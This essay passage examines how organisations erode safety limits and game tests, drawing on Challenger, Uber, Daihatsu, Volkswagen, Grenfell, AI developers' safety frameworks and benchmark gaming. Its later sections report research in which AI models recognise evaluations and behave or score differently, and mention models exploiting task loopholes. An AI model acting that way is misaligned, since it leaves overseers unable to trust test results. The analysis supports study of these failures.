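NASA justified the 1984 decision with a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, only about 5% more than the predicted maximum of 0.090. The prediction also assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal and lost almost twice the predicted maximum.

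NASA also made the damage more frequent by tightening a leak check. Before a flight, technicians pressurised the space between the rings to test whether they sealed. The putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure, but this blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure doubled, and to 88% when it doubled again. Both organisations knowingly accepted this side effect because they wanted to be sure the joints passed the test.

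### Six waivers in a row

In July 1985, after engineers had inspected the O-ring that never sealed, Marshall imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint blocked further launches until someone resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. The Commission noted that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who imposed the constraint, then regularly waived it. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger.

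Mulloy explained that a constraint required his team to address the problem at each readiness review, by checking that the latest damage was still within their experience. But every damaged booster that came back added to that experience, so after a ring was found in worse condition than any before it, similar damage to a later ring could pass the check.

Senior managers could not object to the waivers because they had not heard of them. The Commission found no mention of the constraint in any readiness review briefing. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), even the NASA official who headed the review panel did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived it. By the time an 18-page analysis of the cold flight in January 1985 reached headquarters, it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

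In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for more than about six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close the O-ring problem although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded Thiokol's request in their tracking system on December 18 and marked the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the closure an error. He testified that the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review because the system showed the problem as closed.

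The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, recounts that Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. The Commission reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

The managers did look at temperature, but they compared only the flights on which rings had suffered damage. Those flights were spread across the whole range from 53 to 75 °F, with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have changed the picture. On the Commission's count, rings had suffered on three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above and on all four of the flights at 63 °F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

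$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%$$

Challenger's joint was at about 31 °F, far colder than on any earlier flight.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and called the process the normalisation of deviance. By deviance she meant that the boosters were not behaving as they were supposed to. Engineers see something unexpected, investigate it, find reasons to tolerate it, and go ahead with the flight. When the flight succeeds, they treat the tolerated condition as normal and judge the next surprise against it.

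Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed their procedures and believed what they signed. If she is right, stricter punishment for breaking rules would not have helped much. Someone needed to keep asking how far the boosters had moved from the original design, which was meant to keep the gas from ever touching the rings.

The Commission judged the managers more harshly. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. The 24 successful launches before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, because by the formula for clean test runs they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

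It is harder to establish how much the schedule contributed. The disputed 1983 waiver is the clearest sign in the history of the seals that it did. A Thiokol supervisor also wrote in August 1985 that some of the long-term fixes would take several years. Grounding the Shuttle until the joint was fixed could therefore have stopped the programme for a long time, whereas a new waiver required only a new argument before each flight.

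### A one-second delay in Uber's braking

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

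| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside its path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began suppressing emergency braking |
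| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The early detection did not help because the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification. It kept reclassifying her, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing there.

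When the software finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist and might then brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

Uber had reason to worry about false positives. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. The NTSB does not say that needless braking caused any of these crashes, but braking hard without warning makes them more likely.

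After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within fixed limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. It did not brake fully to reduce the speed of impact, even though hitting someone at a lower speed is much less dangerous.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented this collision. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at once within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. With the less restrictive limit on build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. (The calculation ignores any lag in the brakes themselves.)

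### The missing backups

A delay in automatic braking is easier to defend if something else can stop the car. The test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have done. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

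Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two operators in each self-driving test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

The operator in Tempe looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to its records. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Uber filmed its operators but reviewed the recordings only occasionally. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

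The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed weak state oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In 2018, journalists reported that Uber had tuned its software to give passengers a smooth ride and that its engineers were under pressure to get the cars ready for launch. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes neither claim. It does confirm that Uber added the delay to prevent false alarms, and fewer false alarms would also make the ride smoother. But the crash is much stronger evidence about the effects of weakening a filter and its backups together than about how deadlines affect engineers.

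Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed the delay, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this is weak evidence about whether the old software needed the delay.

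### Anthropic narrows its security standard

An AI developer can loosen a limit by editing a document. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of how its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed since 2023.

Anthropic relaxed a testing deadline after missing it. Its policy required new tests every three months, and in the first year the company finished one round three days late because it was improving its methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to cross a threshold before anyone checks.

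A more controversial change, to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, took effect on May 14, 2025. The standard sets out the protections that Anthropic requires for models above certain capability thresholds, including protections against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders" in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

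Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened a security requirement just before it had to meet it. The exclusion covered any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", and Anthropic did not say how many employees had that access. If a large share of the technical staff did, the change was far from minor. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee's account.

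Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might not have met the old standard when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. He had no proof and acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary security measures that would have been too burdensome to keep.

Anthropic argued that the excluded threat mattered little to the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. One was that the model would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and amateurs are unlikely to steal a model with an insider's help. The other was that AI would take over the work of junior AI researchers, a risk Anthropic thought did not depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that someone could steal a model for other reasons and then spread it widely, and that a rival could use a stolen model capable of AI research to speed up its own work.

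Anthropic's reasons at least concern the hazard, so the change could have been legitimate tuning. But neither reason depends on anything discovered that May, so the company could have given both when it first wrote the standard. The change control that engineers use elsewhere would have required it to show what had changed since then and how many employees the exclusion covered. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the change removed an unnecessary burden or a large part of the protection.

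### Dropping the commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the new version with the old one.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting weights against theft by states | Planned as a requirement at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
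| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite mainly loosened promises about the future. The company argued that pausing while others continued would do little good, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also admitted that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

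Much of the case for the rewrite is that a developer that drops the penalty may be more honest about the danger, and Williams and Freund find this fairly persuasive. They reacted negatively at first, but on reflection they preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

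The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, failed to correct it, and so lost some trust when it dropped the commitment.

They also see a real loss in dropping the promise to pause. Breaking that promise by launching a dangerous model would have brought public criticism and perhaps action by regulators. Launching after publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable would probably cause less of an outcry. Other companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might drop their own commitments without adding similar reports. Anthropic also still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

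Anthropic has since addressed some of these concerns. In April 2026, it added a statement that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Its decision in November to delay training its next model shows that a developer can slow down without having promised to. But because the company no longer has a rule for when to pause, nobody can use the policy to judge whether that delay was long enough.

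### Requirements that depend on a rival

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

One argument for such a clause, which also applies to Anthropic's relative limit on cybersecurity requests, is that blocking one model does little good if another offers the same dangerous help. Another is that a developer that kept its limits might lose customers to the rival, which could leave more people using the less safe product.

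But two dangerous models can do more harm than one. The second might be cheaper, easier to use or better at a step where the first one fails. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also sets a low standard if the rival has hardly any. And the developer that benefits from the adjustment decides whether the two systems are comparable.

The effect can build up when several companies reason this way. In a hypothetical example, five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the existing total risk by 10%. Each developer can say that its own contribution is small, but together they raise the risk by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A limit on each company's addition would never stop this increase, but a fixed limit on total risk eventually would.

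### Thresholds too vague to break

If a threshold is vague enough, a company can interpret it as it likes without rewriting it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

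All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and left it unclear who had the final say. A manager who wants to launch on time can then effectively raise the threshold by reading "severe" more narrowly, and outsiders would see no change in the text.

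The assessment also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible corrections from unjustified weakening. Several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

The assessment covers what the companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires, so the low scores do not prove that the companies handle risk badly. The scores also involve judgment, and they measure the companies against practices that other industries took decades to develop. Still, a framework combining the best practices of the twelve companies would score 54%, so most of them could improve a good deal by copying one another.

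Some vagueness is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what future models will be able to do. An overly precise threshold can also miss the danger, as NASA's old 4% hydrogen limit did. But a company can admit uncertainty and still name the evidence it will use, who will decide, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. The frameworks often lacked even this. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

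### Deciding by judgment when tests stop helping

Even a clear threshold becomes hard to apply when the tests for it are too easy. Suppose a developer uses 20 research tasks to decide whether a model can replace a junior researcher. While models solve only five or ten, they are clearly well short of the threshold. Once every new model solves 19 or 20, the developer can no longer tell from the test whether a model is just good at short tasks or could do the whole job. The developer then has to write harder tests, which takes time, or rely on the opinions of people who have used the model.

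On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Subjective assessments can be useful because an engineer who has worked with a model for a month may know about weaknesses that no test covers, such as a tendency to lose track of a long project. But if 20 of a developer's engineers all say that the model falls short, their agreement is weaker evidence than 20 independent test results. They work for the same company, talk to one another and have probably heard when the launch is due, and some may own shares in the company, so they could all sincerely make the same mistake.

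The wording of the question also matters. Staff may answer differently when asked whether a model can replace a junior researcher today than when asked whether it could after three months of work on the software around it. A developer that settles on the question only after hearing what its staff think can choose the one that gives the more convenient answer.

Anthropic tried not to depend on such judgments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report together with its decision. Outsiders could then examine the argument, although Anthropic wrote the report itself and published only an external version.

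Two weeks later, the February rewrite replaced the old threshold with the much higher one about compressing two years of progress into one, just as tests were ceasing to show clearly whether models had reached the old one. It also dropped the old threshold's requirement to make a full case that Anthropic had reduced the relevant risks to an acceptable level. The company presented the change as part of a broader overhaul, and its new risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

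Readers noticed that the new threshold could refer either to researchers becoming twice as productive or to AI capabilities as a whole advancing twice as fast. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant only the second. That condition is probably harder to meet, because a shortage of computing power could hold back progress even if researchers became twice as productive.

A developer can decide in advance what to do when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had done this for the weapons threshold that led it to use ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Its rule required the stronger protections once it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. With Opus 4.6, the company was still willing to say that the model fell short, and the stronger requirement did not apply. Both decisions may have been correct. But when the evidence is close to the line, a deadline has less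 influence on the decision if the developer must confidently rule out a crossing before launch.

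## Altering the test, its inputs or the product tested

Over more than three decades, some staff at Daihatsu, a Toyota-owned Japanese maker of small cars, altered test cars, equipment and reports so that the results met existing crash-safety limits. When a team changes what a test measures, the limit stays the same, so people who see only the result have no reason to doubt it. Loosening the limit would at least leave a changed number that someone could question.

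### Daihatsu's crash tests

A carmaker has to show the authorities that a new model meets safety and environmental standards before selling it. In April 2023, Daihatsu admitted that staff had modified the door trim of cars used in side-collision tests. The affected cars included 88,000 made in Thailand and Malaysia, according to Osaki's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. In May, the company disclosed that staff had switched left-side and right-side data from a test in which a car hits a pole sideways.

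A committee of outside experts then looked for similar cases, using interviews, questionnaires, a hotline and forensic searches of computer files. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), published on December 20, reports that the committee found 174 more irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 models and three engines. Toyota sold 22 of the models under its own name, and Mazda and Subaru sold others. The oldest case dated from 1989.

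Daihatsu staff cheated at three stages. Some testers tampered with the vehicles or the equipment. Some of those preparing reports for the authorities deliberately miscopied figures from the company's internal reports. Others put false data in the internal reports, either inventing results or taking them from elsewhere. An auditor who compared the official reports with the internal ones would have caught only the miscopied figures.

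In airbag tests on several models, staff also used a different control computer from the one in the cars sold to customers. The computer controls when the airbag inflates, so a good result from such a test may be weak evidence of how the production car would perform.

The committee blamed managers for pushing short development times without doing anything to prevent such irregularities. Osaki reports that the committee called the schedule "excessively tight and rigid". Its chairman, Makoto Kaiami, said employees were under intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt, because every extra attempt destroys a car and costs money.

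A plan that leaves no room for a failed test is likely to go wrong even if the design is good. Suppose a new car has to pass 20 independent tests and has a 95% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all of them the first time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, someone has to ask for more time and another car. According to Daihatsu, its front-line staff could not ask for help when they needed it.

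Tight schedules gave people a reason to falsify results, but they do not fully explain the irregularities. Toyota regrets that the growing number of models it ordered from Daihatsu after 2013 may have been a burden, but some of the irregularities are much older than that. The committee also pointed to managers who lacked expertise and to a workplace where nobody would have noticed cheating. This poor supervision let the falsification continue for years.

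Daihatsu later checked the affected models, partly by testing real cars. It found one possible breach of the safety rules: the doors of two closely related models, the Daihatsu Cast and the Toyota Pixis Joy, might not unlock properly after a side collision. It recalled both models in January 2024. Daihatsu said the cars met the legal standards in all other cases. TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside certification body, confirmed that the checks and their results were valid. When the findings were announced, neither Daihatsu nor Toyota knew of any accident connected with the irregularities.

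Most of the cars in the falsified tests appear to have been safe enough to pass, so the cheating looks especially pointless. But the staff involved could not have counted on a pass, because they had skipped or spoiled the tests they needed to find out. The fault in the door locks was discovered only when someone did the checks properly. Daihatsu had to stop shipping every model it made, which probably cost far more than crash-testing a few extra cars.

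As one of its later reforms, Daihatsu now has managers check at each project milestone how much certification work the project involves and whether the schedule allows for it, according to Toyota. This addresses the cause more directly than telling staff to be honest, because managers can move the date before anyone is tempted to alter a test.

### Products that recognise a test

A manufacturer can design a product to behave better during a test. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of doing this with nearly half a million diesel cars. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the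 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the cars passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, while a BMW diesel mostly stayed within it.

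In facts it agreed with US prosecutors in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had concluded they could not build a diesel that met the stricter US limits and still attracted enough buyers. The schedule was not its main motive for cheating. The first cars did have to be ready for a launch, which might explain why the company started, but not why it was still selling cars with such software six model years later.

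An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having designed it to. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 models that anyone can download and found that 24 could recognise signs of a test better than chance. The best did so moderately well, scoring 0.714 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

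The wording of a test also changed how the models behaved. Presenting a request as hypothetical reduced flat refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 comparisons between wordings showed a statistically significant difference, and the largest was a 30-point rise in compliance. If the researchers used the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce about seven such results, so there is probably a real effect, but it is far from universal. The effect may sometimes make a model's test score too low, if the model takes a hypothetical question as a sign that it is being tested and refuses less often.

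*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) gives clearer evidence of scores that are too high. The researchers trained three families of models on about 106 million tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial documents describing seven typical features of AI evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore accidentally raise a model's score by training it on texts about how testers work. Some models go further and exploit loopholes in their tasks, as NIST, the US standards institute, has described.

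The West Virginia researchers' method applies only partly to AI. A developer can compare a model's test results with a sample of its answers to real users, and a large difference would be a warning. But real users seldom make the most dangerous requests, so the comparison is least useful for checking how the model responds to them.

### Fire tests on a different wall

On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the building's cladding panels and insulation.

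In one of the British fire tests that these companies used, a laboratory builds a whole section of wall, including its insulation and cladding, lights a large fire at the bottom and measures the temperature higher up. The result applies only to that combination of materials.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, failed this test in February 2014. It passed on a second attempt in May, with a wall that contained extra fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors and thinner cladding panels in front so that the boards did not stand out. Celotex then promoted the insulation for tall buildings and gave customers a description of the tested wall that omitted the boards, so a builder who followed it exactly would have built an untested wall.

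Another manufacturer, Kingspan, tested its insulation in 2005 and later changed how it made the product. It kept using the old result, although walls with the new version failed badly in later tests. The 2005 sample was genuine when tested, but it no longer represented the product after the change. Similarly, an AI developer's tests on an early checkpoint may not apply to the model it releases.

Arconic, which made the cladding panels, sold them in a flat, riveted form and in a folded form called a cassette. The cassettes did far worse in fire tests, but Arconic used the riveted panels' better result to sell both. The inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes from 2005 until after the fire. Grenfell Tower had cassettes, and the inquiry had found earlier that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. The insulation mattered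 less, so the boards hidden in Celotex's test are probably not why the fire was so deadly.

The inquiry found that senior staff at BRE, the laboratory that tested products for Celotex and Kingspan, had advised manufacturers on how best to meet the criteria. BRE should have been a check on manufacturers, but an evaluator who helps a client pass can no longer give an independent opinion of the product.

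Here too, the main motive was commercial rather than a deadline. Celotex wanted to start selling insulation for tall buildings, as Kingspan already did, and a few months' delay would not have made its insulation less combustible. Arconic had 12 years to tell its customers the truth, so time pressure does not explain why it didn't.

### Easier inputs

A team can also leave the product alone and change the test cases. Suppose an AI filter has to catch 95% of the 400 harmful requests in a test set, and it catches 360, or 90%. If the team added 400 easy requests and the filter caught them all, its score would rise to 760 out of 800, or 95%. Removing missed requests takes far less work. If the team finds reasons to discard 22 of the 40 misses, the filter scores 360 out of 378, or 95.2%.

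A reviewer comparing the two versions of the test could overlook 22 deletions more easily than 400 new requests, especially if each deletion has a plausible explanation. The reviewer should therefore ask how many of the discarded requests the filter had missed. If someone had chosen 22 of the 400 without knowing the results, about two would have been misses.

Some scores also reward a favourable mixture of inputs so strongly that a useless product does well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which AI models read 571 records of AI agents at work and decide whether each is safe or unsafe. Testers often summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall:

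$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Imagine a judge that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It flags every record, so its recall is 1 and its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models compared. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

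If someone removed enough safe records to make 80% of the rest unsafe, the judge that reads nothing would score 0.89. The audit does not recommend this change, and notes that the same judge gets only 0.5, the same as guessing, on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. Adding or removing ordinary safe records at random also leaves balanced accuracy unchanged, although a team could still raise it by removing the hardest ones.

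### Trying again until it passes

Any test with some randomness will occasionally pass a product that should fail. If a system has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^k$$

That comes to 49% with three attempts and 89% with ten. Someone reading a launch summary that reports only the final pass would think the system had passed a test that stops 80% of such products, when the whole procedure, with ten attempts, stopped only 11%.

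The Daihatsu case shows that one attempt can be too few, since a good product sometimes fails and people then have a strong reason to cheat. A team can allow several attempts and make each one harder to pass. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5%, it has to lower the chance per attempt to about 1.7% for three attempts or 0.5% for ten, which in practice means a longer test or a stricter pass mark.

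A team that repairs the product between attempts has a better case for testing again, because it is now testing something different. But even a useless repair gives the product another chance to pass by luck. If engineers test once and then again after each of nine useless repairs, the product gets ten attempts. If it passes the last one, everyone may sincerely believe that the ninth repair worked. A second, separate test of the final version can help check this, because a product that passed by luck has only a 20% chance of doing so again.

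Sometimes a team has a good reason to discard an attempt, such as a broken sensor. It should decide whether the attempt counts before seeing the result, or at least discard passes for the same reasons it discards failures.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can test ten versions of a product once each and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose all ten are equally good and the test has a standard error of 2 points, so scores typically miss the true value by about that much. The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen version looks about 3 points better than it is.

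| Attempts or versions | Chance of at least one lucky pass, at 20% each | Average overstatement of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 89% | 3.1 |
| 27 | 99.8% | 4.0 |

Three points can decide a launch. If the release criterion is 95% and all ten versions really score 93%, any one version has only a 16% chance of reaching the limit by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. (The errors are less independent when every version answers the same questions, as they usually do, and the overstatement is then smaller.)

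The versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score partly selects for real quality. Suppose the true quality of the ten versions varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error. The top-scoring version will score about 4.4 points above the group average, and about half of that lead will reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing that version is sensible, but it is misleading to publish its score as though no other versions had been tested.

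*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI companies were doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The website uses the votes to score each model. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and 10 from Google. Companies could withdraw a private version without the public ever seeing its score.

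Many of the researchers acknowledge that they worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company whose models compete on the website. They also tried the method themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

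LMArena, the company behind the website, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test private versions, that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submitted more versions because they made more models. It also said the difference between the two copies' scores was only statistical noise.

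LMArena is right about the noise. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so two copies of one model would typically differ by about 12, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can keep the 1,069 and withdraw the 1,052 gets a higher score by chance. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to explain by luck alone, so a developer choosing the higher score there might well have picked a model that voters really preferred.

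The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. By its own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points. LMArena's figure seems more realistic for luck alone, because a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a typical error of about 65 points, three times the margin of error in the researchers' own experiment.

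The bias also shrinks as the chosen model collects new votes, since luck in the old votes does not affect the new ones. If a model starts with an 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce it to about 5.5 points. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 therefore marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. The April 2026 policy, from the company now called Arena, keeps this rule. Under it, Arena also still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the developer, so the public does not learn how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published and for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

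Meta's launch raised a second problem, similar to Celotex's wall. The leaderboard listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, not the one that people could download. The website's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version and tightened their rules. Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score for a model just before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one.

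Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not which are safe, but choosing among 27 versions by their scores on a safety test creates the same upward bias. A fixed safety test has no stream of new votes to remove that bias, so the developer has to test the chosen version again on fresh requests.

### How a held-out set wears out

Each time a team changes the product in response to its score on a held-out test set, some information about that set gets into the product. The score gradually comes to measure how well the product handles that particular set.

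A test set becomes unreliable fastest if engineers can read the requests that the filter missed. Suppose a filter misses 20 of 400 harmful requests, and the engineers add a rule to block each one. The filter now catches all 400. If the rules are so narrow that they catch nothing else, it still misses about 5% of new harmful requests, as before. If the engineers instead found and fixed a general weakness, the filter may have become much better. The filter scores 100% on the old set in both cases, so the team needs new requests to tell them apart.

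A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, even if the engineers see only the total score. With 400 requests and a true recall of 95%, the standard error is about 1.1 points. Choosing the best of ten settings can overstate recall by up to 1.7 points on average, and choosing the best of a hundred by up to 2.7. The engineers may not think of this as training on the test.

A public test becomes less reliable as many developers tune their models against it, and some may train on its questions directly. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena. A model trained without the data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the same style. A version trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% but improved little at other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions, uses an AI judge and doesn't represent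 the live Chatbot Arena website. This is a fair objection to claims about the website's rankings, but fixed tests with AI judges are common in safety evaluation.

Rewriting a test's familiar questions can also lower a model's score. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote the prompts of a public safety test from 2024 and gave both sets to 14 AI models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model refused every harmful request, the average score in English fell by 0.06. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth. If the release threshold had been 0.75, the model would have passed with the old prompts and failed with the new ones.

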